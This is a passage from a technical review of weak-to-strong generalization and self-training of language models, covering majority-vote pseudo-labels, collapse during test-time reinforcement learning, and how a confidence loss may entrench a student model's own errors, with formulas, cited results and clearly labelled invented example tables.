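He and colleagues prove that repeating this process drives the probability of the initial majority answer to 1, and that the remaining gap eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes a minimum amount of progress. They checked this on four problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions, using 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples, kept their lead throughout, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. An answer that starts with a small share can therefore take over, provided no other answer has a larger one.

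### Rise and fall

In longer runs, He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early on, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the samples increasingly agreed with one another while accuracy declined.

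They then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples per problem, and tried four other rewards based on the model's confidence. These choices affected when the decline came, but it came eventually under nearly all settings. The most stable setting for majority voting lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Runs with more samples per problem collapsed sooner. Those with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while those with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass. Larger models also collapsed sooner, in comparisons of models with up to 8 billion parameters.

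The convergence theorem alone does not predict this fall. If every problem settled on its initial majority answer, accuracy would rise to that of the initial majority votes and stay there. Real runs can end above or below that level. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 1,024 samples was right on 50.8% of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 contest. After majority-vote training on those problems, 68.1% of its individual samples were correct. Collapsed runs end far below their initial majority accuracy. Both outcomes are probably due to shared weights, because training on one problem also affects the others, which helps at first and hurts once the updates have changed the model broadly.

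An experiment on single problems removes most of this interaction. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500 for 100 passes, rewarding low entropy. They tracked the greedy answer, the one the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. In 22 of the 25 cases, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. The answer went from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

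In the two problems that improved, the highest-reward sample was usually right even though the greedy answer was wrong at first. In the one that got worse, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong. The accuracy to check before training is therefore the accuracy of the self-label, the answer that training will reinforce. A model's ordinary benchmark score may not measure this, since its answers can be chosen in a different way.

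### Small datasets and wrong votes

A low starting accuracy did not always lead to collapse. He et al. trained the same model on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the runs on 32 problems again stayed stable and the runs on 512 again collapsed.

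They then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority vote was wrong, with more than 40% of 64 samples agreeing on the wrong answer. At a few early steps, one or two of the majority votes used as training answers were right, but after step 100 all 32 were wrong. The model still improved on two sets of competition problems that it had not trained on.

He and colleagues' explanation is that a small dataset leads to local overfitting, in which the model memorizes answers to a few problems without changing how it handles others. As evidence, they measured how far the trained model's output distribution on the training problems had moved from the original model's. The distance was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training on 512. A factor of two seems rather small to explain the difference between stability and collapse, and memorizing wrong answers does not alone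 explain why other answers improved. They mention earlier work that attributes early gains in this kind of training to learning the expected output format. A wrong majority vote can teach the format just as well as a correct one, because both reward solutions that end in a clearly marked answer.

In a related test, one model trained separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Each time, its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Those two problems had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so its confidence was already known to favor their correct answers. The test shows that sharpening can transfer between problems, but because both test problems were favorable, it doesn't show how often the transfer helps.

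### Wrong preferences and sampling noise

A majority vote can be wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because a limited number of samples happened to favor some other answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. For a question with two possible answers, let $\rho$ be the probability that a single sample is correct. With $m$ independent samples, the chance that the vote differs from the model's most likely answer is at most

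$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

This chance shrinks rapidly as the number of samples grows, so the vote becomes reliably right if $\rho$ is above one half and reliably wrong if it is below.

If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the exponent is $-0.02m$. With 65 samples, the probability that the vote is right is at most $e^{-1.3} = 0.27$, so the vote is wrong at least 73% of the time. With 255 samples, the bound is $e^{-5.1} = 0.006$, so the vote is wrong at least 99% of the time. The bound is loose for small votes, and the actual error rate with 65 samples is about 95%. A single sample would be wrong only 60% of the time, so voting makes the self-label considerably less accurate.

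More samples therefore make the vote reflect the model's preferences more closely, whether or not these are correct. This helps to explain why two findings seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 samples on 83 competition problems and found that more samples gave steadier improvement, while He and colleagues found that more samples led to earlier collapse. Wang and colleagues used a mathematics model that started at 47% accuracy on their problems, whereas He and colleagues used a small general model and a much larger set of problems. He and colleagues also suggest that larger votes strengthen the push towards the majority answer, which would speed up any run, including one moving towards wrong answers.

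With more than two possible answers, the correct one wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong answer. A model that is right 10% of the time can still produce a correct vote if its mistakes are scattered over many different numbers. In the yes-or-no tasks of weak-to-strong training, every mistake lands on the same wrong answer. The self-label there also comes directly from the student's probability, so it has no sampling noise and is wrong only when the student prefers the wrong answer.

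Wang and colleagues trained and tested five models on the same 30 problems from the AIME 2025 contest. The table shows the average accuracy of individual samples for ordinary majority-vote training.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% | 17.4% |
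| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% | 15.2% |

As the Qwen2.5-1.5B model collapsed, its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The accuracy of its majority votes stayed close to zero throughout, but the share of samples agreeing with the majority climbed steadily towards one. The rise in agreement is more informative than the small drop in accuracy, because someone who watched only the agreement curve would have seen a model becoming more and more certain.

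The two weakest models collapsed under all four training methods in the comparison, including Wang and colleagues' own, which updates more cautiously when the vote is fragmented. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. However, it addresses only sampling noise, so it does not update more cautiously when nearly all samples agree on a wrong answer.

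This dataset had 30 problems, fewer than the ones He and colleagues found safe. The choice of test problems may explain the different results. He and colleagues tested on problems outside the training set, though the votes on their 32 training problems were all wrong by the end. Wang and colleagues tested on the training problems, where locking in a wrong answer directly lowers the score. A small dataset may protect the model's other abilities, but it does not protect its answers to the training problems. Weak-to-strong training usually aims to improve a model on a whole task, so both kinds of damage matter.

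Starting accuracy alone does not predict the outcome across tasks either. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 39.5% and fell to 10.9% after ordinary majority-vote training. On 83 contest problems with open answers, the same model started lower, at 22.0%, and rose to 33.6%. Perhaps its mistakes concentrate on one tempting option in multiple-choice questions but vary more in open answers. The multiple-choice set was also much larger, with 1,351 questions, which fits He and colleagues' finding about size. The training method mattered too, since the more cautious method ended at 45.3% on the multiple-choice questions.

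### Measuring the starting model

One way to assess a starting model is to train it briefly on its own votes and measure how long it takes to collapse. He and colleagues propose measuring this with the model collapse step, the first training step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of samples that receive the same reward from the majority vote as they would from the correct answer. It approaches zero only when nearly all samples for nearly every problem agree on a wrong answer. To shorten the test, they used settings that hasten collapse, including a mini-batch of one.

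Across seven models from three families, the collapse happened between steps 14 and 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The collapse step predicted this gain better than a common measure based on how often at least one of many samples is correct, and finding it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The starting model's earlier training made a large difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by about step 200 on the default settings, while a model of the same size trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout.

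He and colleagues say the test needs no correct answers, but they use correct answers to define reward accuracy. Someone without labels could watch for unanimous votes instead, but unanimity doesn't show whether the votes are right. The test also ranks models by how much they would gain from correct rewards, which isn't quite what matters in weak-to-strong training. A student might have a late collapse step and still hold confident false beliefs about one topic.

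A small labelled sample is a more direct way to answer that question. Wang and colleagues note that, without outside information, it is generally impossible to tell whether a model's most likely answer is wrong. A few hundred questions with trustworthy labels, drawn at random from the intended training questions, provide that information before the main run begins. Researchers can use them to check whether the student is right more often when it is more confident, both overall and within subgroups.

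This invented example shows why the subgroups matter. In a labelled sample, the student answers 200 of the questions with at least 90% confidence.

| Questions answered with at least 90% confidence | Number | Student right | Supervisor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a negation | 160 | 158 (99%) | 120 (75%) |
| With a negation | 40 | 18 (45%) | 28 (70%) |
| All | 200 | 176 (88%) | 148 (74%) |

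In the bottom row, the student's accuracy is close to its stated confidence, and by the net-gain rule its answers should gain 14 points over the supervisor's. But on questions with a negation, the same rule gives a loss of 25 points. The 22 confident mistakes on those questions share a cause, so their self-labels would reinforce one another, much as the irrelevant feature grew in Chen and colleagues' second example.

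Forty questions are enough to detect a problem of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the student's accuracy on them is roughly 30% to 60%, well below the 90% that its confidence implies. With ten questions, the interval would be about twice as wide and the result could easily be chance, so it is worth collecting extra labels for small subgroups that a random sample would barely cover.

The sample should test the student at the point in training when its self-labels will begin to be used. A pretrained model that has not yet learned the task may give poor answers that a short period of training on weak labels would fix. For yes-or-no tasks, the student's probability measures its confidence. For written solutions, a practical substitute is to draw perhaps 64 samples per question and record the most common answer and the share of samples that agree with it. If answers with high agreement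 are wrong as often as answers with low agreement, neither drawing more samples nor setting a cut-off on agreement will make the self-labels more accurate.

Checking accuracy by subgroup finds a problem only if someone thinks to check the right subgroup. Obvious candidates are topic, question length, source, wording and the position of the correct option. Another test, which needs no labels, is to change a feature that should not matter and see whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues measured how much their classifier's score varied when the same digit appeared in different colors. For a language model, one could reorder the options or rephrase the question. If the student's confident answers change under such edits, it is relying on something irrelevant.

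The hardest part of this check may be finding reliable labels for difficult questions. Weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks that people cannot judge reliably, so the questions with reliable labels tend to be easier. A student can be well calibrated on those questions but overconfident on harder ones. If experts can settle even a few dozen of the difficult questions, their labels will be expensive but probably more useful for this check than labels for several hundred easy questions.

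## What weak-to-strong experiments show about the student's own errors

A labelled sample can reveal a student's mistakes before training. Researchers must count the student's own errors separately from those it copies from the supervisor to find out whether the auxiliary confidence loss then entrenches them. Most published experiments report only accuracy or performance gap recovered (PGR), and both can improve while the student's own errors become more common, if the number of mistakes it copies from the supervisor falls by more.

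Burns and colleagues obtained a large rise in median PGR with their smallest supervisor and largest student, but this leaves the question open. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. The loss also helped little or did harm when the student and supervisor were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. The net-gain rule fits this pattern, since a student barely better than its supervisor gains little by keeping its own answers. But a loss term that merely disturbed training would also do the most harm where there was little to gain.

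### Reading the agreement plots

Burns and colleagues measured how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer on test questions, and plotted this separately for questions the supervisor got right and wrong. With yes-or-no questions, any error the student makes where the supervisor is wrong is the same mistake, and counts as agreement. The student's own errors appear as disagreement where the supervisor is right, so any harm from self-labels should appear in that plot.

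The confidence loss significantly reduced the student's overall agreement with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues attribute the fall "primarily" to the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For questions the supervisor got right, they plot agreement but don't give numbers or discuss the curves. Their wording allows for a smaller fall in agreement on these questions too, which would mean the student made more errors of its own.

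Three figures are enough to settle the matter for any run on yes-or-no questions. If $p$ is the supervisor's accuracy, $s$ the student's accuracy and $a$ their overall agreement, then as shares of all questions

$$\text{own errors} = \frac{1+p-a-s}{2}, \qquad \text{shared errors} = \frac{1+a-p-s}{2}$$

Here is an invented example with a supervisor that is right 70% of the time.

| Training | Student accuracy | Agreement | Own errors | Shared errors |
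|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 76% | 84% | 5% | 19% |
| With the confidence loss | 84% | 74% | 6% | 10% |

Agreement with the supervisor fell by ten points. Nine of those points came from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, so it would be fair to say the fall was "primarily" due to this. Accuracy rose by eight points, but the student's own errors also rose, from 5% to 6%. In general, the student's own errors increase whenever agreement falls by more than accuracy rises.

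In a few of the most successful settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. Burns and colleagues take this to mean that the student had learned the true task better than it had learned the labels it was trained on. By the formulas above, agreement is lower than accuracy exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. The student's own errors don't affect this comparison, so it could have made many of them even in these settings.

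The plots also show only final answers, so they don't show whether the student's own errors were there from the start or developed during training. Self-labels don't explain all of the resistance to copying the supervisor's mistakes, because larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller students did even without the loss.

PGR can also hide the student's own errors because the ceiling model makes mistakes. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong on 29 of every 1,000 test questions. A student could therefore reach a PGR of 1 while still making 29 errors per 1,000 questions that its supervisor's labels could have corrected. Goel and colleagues conclude that the real ceiling for weak-to-strong training is higher than the usual estimate.

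### Supervisors with artificial errors

Burns and colleagues also tested supervisors whose mistakes followed a pattern chosen by the experimenter. They began with linear classifiers trained on a mid-sized model's internal representation of SciQ questions. The student used all the features in that representation and the supervisor used only some, so the student could in principle reproduce any supervisor's answers exactly. The student ended up little more accurate than its supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

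Another experiment combined the two kinds of mistake by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, averaging away the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

Next, they took correct labels for several language datasets and flipped as many as the weak model would have got wrong. In separate versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently right. Label accuracy was the same in every version, but performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely.

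The version with flipped labels on confidently correct answers could have been a good test of the student's own errors. If every wrong label falls on a question that the strong model answers correctly, then every question it gets wrong has a correct label, so all of its mistakes are its own. Burns and colleagues could have measured how many of those mistakes the correct labels fixed with and without the loss, but they report PGR and overall agreement instead.

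In a last test, every question included an added sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's opinion, which made imitation trivial. Average PGR was 0.002 without the confidence loss and 0.046 with it, compared with roughly 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The loss still helped on several tasks, but the 0.046 average had a reported uncertainty of ±0.108.

The result is probably poor because the student learns during warm-up to predict the supervisor's answer from the question, so by the time $\alpha$ is high, it makes the supervisor's errors too. If so, the loss preserves whatever predictions the student makes when self-labels begin to affect training, which may differ from those it made after pretraining.

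### A replication on open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with much smaller models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The team trained on 25 datasets and dropped four on which all models were almost perfect. They computed PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Students outperformed their supervisors on all 21 remaining datasets.

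With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21. A fair coin would give 16 or more heads out of 21 only about 1% of the time. Two tests that also use the size of the differences gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.135 for a t-test and 0.079 for a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size.

The gap between the count and the tests suggests that the confidence loss usually helped a little and occasionally did more substantial harm. The Wilcoxon p-value implies that, when the 21 differences are ranked from smallest to largest, the five datasets where the loss did worse had an average rank of about 15, while the 16 where it did better had an average rank of just under 10. Groups of entrenched student errors on a few datasets could produce this pattern, but so could chance.

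EleutherAI also tried two other ways of using the student's confidence:

- The entropy penalty from the one-question calculation.
- A "confidence window", which trains on the weak labels only where the student is unsure. The cut-off was the median confidence of the weak labels.

Neither was convincingly better than ordinary training. The confidence window doesn't train the student on its own labels, but it can still preserve the student's errors, because a student that is confidently wrong about a question never trains on the weak label for it, even when that label is correct.

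Other experiments relied more on what the student already represented. In one, the team used a trained student to relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The team suggested that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if it is unrelated to the task.

In one weak-to-strong experiment, researchers fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's activations and the weak labels, then trained the student on the classifiers' predictions. This gave poor results on many datasets, although it sometimes did better than ordinary training. If the strong model's existing representations were a reliable guide wherever they conflicted with the weak labels, this method should have helped more consistently. The evidence is indirect, though, since a simple classifier can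 fail to find information that the full model can use.

None of this contradicts the large gains that Burns and colleagues reported. EleutherAI estimates that its two models fall in a part of the Burns plots where the loss had little effect. The student used about 256 times as much training compute as the supervisor, according to EleutherAI's rule of thumb that compute grows with the square of model size. The models in the original study spanned seven orders of magnitude in compute.

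### Later tests of the loss

In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the loss on GPT-2 models that learned to pick the more harmless of two responses. They set $\alpha$ to only 0.2 because they trained with small batches and expected the confidence term to make training unstable. They report a slight improvement in accuracy.

The worry about small batches makes sense if the threshold splits each batch in half. With two equally common answers, even a perfect student would receive the wrong self-label on an average of about 10% of examples in a batch of 16 and 7% in a batch of 32.

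A weight of 0.2 also makes this a weak test of entrenchment. In the one-question calculation, a student trained with this weight can keep a wrong answer against a correct weak label only when the supervisor is nearly undecided. At the weights Burns and colleagues used, the student's own errors could survive even when the weak labels are more confident.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They tested the loss on 17 combinations of dataset, supervisor and student, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. In their version of HH-RLHF, the task is to pick the more helpful of two responses. In CAI-Harmless, it is to pick the more harmless one.

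| Dataset | Accuracy with ordinary training | Pairs improved by the loss | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | 93.1–96.5% | 1 of 6 | −0.1 points |
| HH-RLHF | 66.0–68.5% | 6 of 6 | +0.6 points |
| Amazon reviews | 95.5–96.4% | 3 of 3 | +0.5 points |
| ImageNet | 61.7–66.7% | 1 of 2 | +0.7 points |

These figures probably overstate how much the loss helps. Xu and colleagues tried six combinations of maximum weight and warm-up length and reported the best result, whereas ordinary training had no such settings to tune. Most of the differences are also small. With 4,000 test questions and 67% accuracy, sampling error is about 0.7 points, although comparing methods on the same questions reduces its effect. Only two of the HH-RLHF gains are larger than 0.7 points (1.3 and 1.7), and both involve the largest student.

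It is also unclear which version of the loss they used. In Burns and colleagues' formula, the weight that rises from zero during warm-up multiplies the student's own label, but in theirs it multiplies the weak label. If they ran the formula as written, training began on self-labels alone, while the newly added output layer was still making random predictions. This is probably a notation error, since they say that they follow the original method. If it is not, their comparison tests a version of the loss that is especially likely to entrench early mistakes.

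Xu and colleagues also argue from theory that confident students are more likely to outperform their supervisors. They prove a bound of the form

$$\text{student loss} \le \text{supervisor loss} - \text{disagreement} + \text{student entropy} + \epsilon$$

Unlike Mulgund and Pabbaraju's result, this one doesn't assume that the student can learn the correct function. The third term seems to favor a confident student, since lower entropy means greater confidence. But the residual $\epsilon$ depends on the student's distance from the truth, which increases when the student is confident in a wrong answer.

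Suppose the correct answer is "no" and the student raises its probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.95. The entropy of its prediction falls from 0.61 to 0.20, while its loss against the correct answer rises from 1.20 to 3.00. The bound can still hold because its other terms also change. So making a student more confident won't necessarily make it more accurate.

Both groups found that reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of prediction and target, often worked better than the usual form. For a yes-or-no question, it is $-[\,f\log w + (1-f)\log(1-w)\,]$, where $f$ is the student's prediction and $w$ the weak label. Xu and colleagues tested two methods that combine the ordinary and reverse forms, and at least one of them beat the confidence loss in each of 17 comparisons. Neither method uses self-labels, though the researchers tuned both in the same favorable way.

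A student's own errors can still be protected from correction when it isn't trained on self-labels. Reverse cross-entropy pushes the student's logit with strength $f(1-f)\log\frac{1-w}{w}$, where $f$ is the student's probability of "yes" and $w$ is the weak label. This push is very small when the student is confident. If the weak label is correct at 0.1 and the student wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the push towards "no" is 0.46, compared with 0.60 under ordinary cross-entropy. If the student's probability is 0.99, the figures are 0.02 and 0.89. Training on an isolated question would eventually correct a confident mistake, but a short run may end before then.

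### When the supervisor teaches a preference

All these experiments score the student against a single correct answer. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, separated what the student already knew from what the supervisor was supposed to teach. Weak models answered questions in the voice of a pirate, and a strong model had to learn the voice without being told about it. In one example, the weak model Falcon-7B wrongly answered, in pirate style, that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul Newman.

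In one study, researchers could not train OpenAI's models with a custom loss, so they approximated the confidence loss by including each training question twice, once with the weak model's answer and once with the strong model's own answer. They compared this with bootstrapping, in which the weak model trains an intermediate model that then trains the strong one, and with their own method, refinement. In refinement, the strong model sees some of the weak model's answers as examples and writes new answers in the same style, which then serve as training data.

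GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10 for content (mainly accuracy) and for style. The table gives averages over four weak supervisors, with GPT-4o-mini as the student.

| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

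Mixing in the student's own answers preserved its accuracy but prevented it from learning much of the style. Its plain answers were factually correct but failed the task because they lacked that style. This is the clearest experimental sign that self-labels can keep a student from learning from correct supervision.

The stand-in for the real loss probably exaggerates the effect. Its self-labels came from the student before training and never changed, and from the first step they had the same weight as the weak labels. The real loss recomputes self-labels throughout training, so if a student had picked up the pirate voice during warm-up, its self-labels would then reinforce that voice.

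Somerstep and colleagues describe the trade-off with a linear model. Let $b_w$ be the supervisor's bias, $b_0$ the bias of the student before training, and $\eta$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from that starting point. The student's expected squared error is then at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_w^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_0^2$$

With no penalty, only the supervisor's bias remains. As the penalty grows, the student's own bias replaces it. If both biases equal 1, an equal mixture with $\eta = 1$ reduces the lower limit set by these biases to 0.5, but no value of $\eta$ removes it. The researchers regard the confidence loss as a way of increasing $\eta$.

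Refinement partly avoids this limit because the student adopts the supervisor's style before it writes the new answers. But those answers contain the student's own factual errors, and the supervisor's facts are no longer in the training data to correct them. The content scores don't show how often errors went uncorrected for this reason.

The distinction between facts and preferences matters because the case for self-labels depends on what the student has already learned. The student may well have learned the answer to a science question in pretraining, but it cannot have learned a particular developer's preference for short replies in the same way.

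Suppose a supervisor has correctly learned to prefer the shorter of two replies, while the student prefers the longer one. The loss treats this the same way as a strong student disagreeing with a weak supervisor's mistakes. If the student's self-labels outweigh the supervisor's labels, the student will keep preferring the longer reply in every comparison. Similar questions will not correct this error, because the student makes the same error on them. Checking the replies for factual accuracy would not reveal it either, since both may be accurate.

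Somerstep and colleagues also object that the original study compared students with their weak supervisors but not with the same strong models before fine-tuning. They think weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if training on weak labels improves the strong model. This standard is reasonable, but the criticism is slightly too broad, because Burns and colleagues did make this comparison on chess puzzles. They found that some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

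### Following own errors through a run

Burns and colleagues measured directly how often students copy their supervisors' mistakes, and found that the confidence loss makes them copy fewer. The claim that it also entrenches the students' own errors is an inference from the loss formula, supported by the pirate experiment. We have not yet found a study that tracks these errors through training with this loss, though one may exist.

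Recent work focuses on the supervisor's errors rather than the student's own. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses which of the supervisor's errors a given student will inherit and which it will filter out, to help choose between supervisors. Uzunoğlu and colleagues try to predict which weak labels are correct.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, address the question more directly. They study supervisors that rely on misleading features, such as the background of a photograph, and compare the student's confidence on examples grouped by whether each model is right. They also find that retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about improves its accuracy, which suggests that its confident answers are more reliable on average. But identifying entrenchment would also require knowing what the student would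 have answered without self-labels.

A suitable experiment could start by training one student on weak labels alone until self-labels would begin to matter. The researchers would save this model and use correct labels, which the student never sees, to sort the training questions by whether the weak supervisor or the student is right. They would then continue training two copies of the student on the same data in the same order, one with the confidence loss and one without.

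The invented results below use the same 1,000 questions as the earlier count of which model is right.

| At the point where the runs divide | Questions | Right at the end, weak labels only | Right at the end, with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Only the student right | 200 | 110 | 180 |
| Only the supervisor right | 100 | 60 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 |
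| All | 1,000 | 770 | 805 |

Compared with training on weak labels alone, the loss preserves 70 more of the student's correct answers but leaves 35 more of its own errors uncorrected. Accuracy rises by 3.5 points as a result, but a report of only accuracy or PGR would show just the net effect.

The final answers do not reveal every entrenched error. The table shows no difference between the two runs on the 100 questions that both models get wrong, but the loss might have raised the student's confidence in the wrong answer from 60% to 95%. The researchers should therefore record the average probability of the wrong answer in each group at regular intervals. They should also repeat the sorting on questions outside the training set, because self-labels can affect answers to questions without them.

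Some answers will differ between the two copies by chance. A few more runs without the loss, each starting from the same saved model but with the data in a different order, would show how many of the student's own errors normally go uncorrected in one run but not another. The 35 extra errors would be evidence of entrenchment only if they clearly exceeded that number.

A further check could show whether the student has the information needed to correct its mistakes. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on correct labels to predict answers from a model's final activations. The classifiers' average accuracy was 72% before fine-tuning and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. If such a classifier, tested on questions it had not trained on, found the right answer for many of a student's own errors, the student probably had the information it needed. Comparing the classifier's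 results for the two copies would then show whether the loss had changed only the student's answers or also the information in its activations.

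## Setting the weight and warm-up of the self-labels

The maximum value of $\alpha$ and the length of the warm-up determine when self-labels begin to matter during training. Training then reinforces whatever answers the student gives at that point.

### Why the weight starts at zero

To make a yes-or-no classifier from a language model, developers replace the last layer, which scores every possible next token, with a classification head, which outputs only two scores. Burns and colleagues copied the head's weights from the part of the old layer that scored the tokens "0" and "1". The student's first predictions therefore depend on which digit the pretrained model was more likely to write next, before anything has linked "1" to "yes". Even when a prompt explained what the two digits meant, most model sizes did poorly without fine-tuning, though the largest did much better.

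The code that Burns and colleagues released starts the head at zero instead, so every first prediction is exactly 0.5. The loss function resolves these ties by giving every example the self-label "no". That does no harm, because $\alpha$ is also zero at that step. One step later the predictions differ slightly, and hardening turns even predictions this close to 0.5 into definite targets.

Suppose $\alpha$ were 0.75 from the start. With an uninformative head and a threshold that splits each batch in half, about half the self-labels and half the targets would be wrong, whereas a supervisor with 70% accuracy gets only 30% of its labels wrong. The self-labels would also follow whatever feature happened to rank the examples at first, such as their length, and training would strengthen the student's reliance on it.

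### When the self-label takes over

With a threshold of 0.5, an isolated student can keep a wrong "yes" against a weak label $w$ once $\alpha$ exceeds $(0.5-w)/(1-w)$. This is the earlier condition for two stable answers, solved for $\alpha$. During a linear warm-up, $\alpha$ reaches this value at a point in the run that depends on $w$.

| The student can keep a wrong "yes" against | $\alpha$ needed | Maximum 0.75, 20% warm-up | Maximum 0.5, 20% warm-up | Released code |
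|---|---|---|---|---|
| a weak label of 0.4 | 0.167 | 4.4% of the run | 6.7% | 10% |
| a weak label of 0.3 | 0.286 | 7.6% | 11.4% | 10% |
| a weak label of 0.1 | 0.444 | 11.9% | 17.8% | 10% |
| any weak label above 0 | 0.5 | 13.3% | 20% | 10% |

These points come early in a run of two epochs (passes through the data), the length that Burns and colleagues used. With 10,000 examples in batches of 32, the run has 625 steps. For the largest students, $\alpha$ passes 0.444 at about step 74 and 0.5 at about step 83, which is about 27% of the way through the first epoch. The student has not yet seen the other 73% of the examples, so the self-label already outweighs the weak label when the student first trains on them. If the student has stopped making a mistake on one of those questions by then, it did so because of what it learned from the weak labels on other questions.

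The last column differs because of how the code computes the warm-up. By default, $\alpha$ has a maximum of 0.5 and a warm-up of 10% of the run. During the warm-up, the code multiplies the maximum by the fraction of the whole run completed, not the fraction of the warm-up, so $\alpha$ reaches only 0.05 by the end of the warm-up and then jumps to 0.5. Students therefore train almost entirely on weak labels for a fifth of an epoch, then switch to equal weighting in a single step. According to the accompanying notes, the code is not well tested and its settings differ from the paper's. Anyone who reuses it should plot $\alpha$ before interpreting a run.

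By default, the main script in the released code lowers the learning rate from its peak to nearly zero along a cosine curve, so a warm-up covers a larger share of the learning than of the steps. The first 10% of steps account for about 20% of the summed learning rate, and the first 20% for about 39%.

With a linear warm-up, raising the maximum of $\alpha$ also makes $\alpha$ rise faster. If the maximum goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and the warm-up length stays the same, $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 at 13.3% of the run instead of 20%. If the higher maximum changes the result, reaching 0.5 earlier could be the reason.

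Raising $\alpha$ beyond 0.5 makes the student's answer harder to overturn through training on other questions, though it gives the answer no further protection from its own weak label. In the running example, the wrong answer settles at a logit of 0.2 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and at 1.24 when $\alpha$ is 0.75, so training on similar questions would have to shift the logit about six times as far to correct the answer in the second case. Correct answers become equally hard to overturn, which may be why the higher maximum suits the largest students.

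### Starting too early or too late

If the warm-up is short, the student has barely learned the task when self-labeling begins, and the self-labels reinforce its early mistakes. A long warm-up gives the student time to copy its supervisor's mistakes, which the self-labels then reinforce. The invented figures below track a student trained only on weak labels from a supervisor that is right on 70% of questions.

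| Part of the run completed | Student accuracy | Own errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 10% | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| 20% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 50% | 78% | 5% | 17% |
| 100% | 74% | 4% | 22% |

If self-labels froze the student's answers at one of these points, 20% would be the best choice. Real self-labels don't freeze answers completely, and the student's own errors are easier to undo than the ones it shares with the weak labels. When only the student is wrong, the weak label still pushes it toward the correct answer, but both parts of the target support a shared error. So when two points have about the same accuracy, the earlier one is usually safer.

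Burns and colleagues measured how much training for too long hurts students. On the language tasks, stopping ordinary training when accuracy on the true labels was highest gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, stopping by true labels beat stopping by weak labels by about 15 points with ordinary training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. This is consistent with the confidence loss keeping a student near its best point, but it doesn't show which errors the loss preserved.

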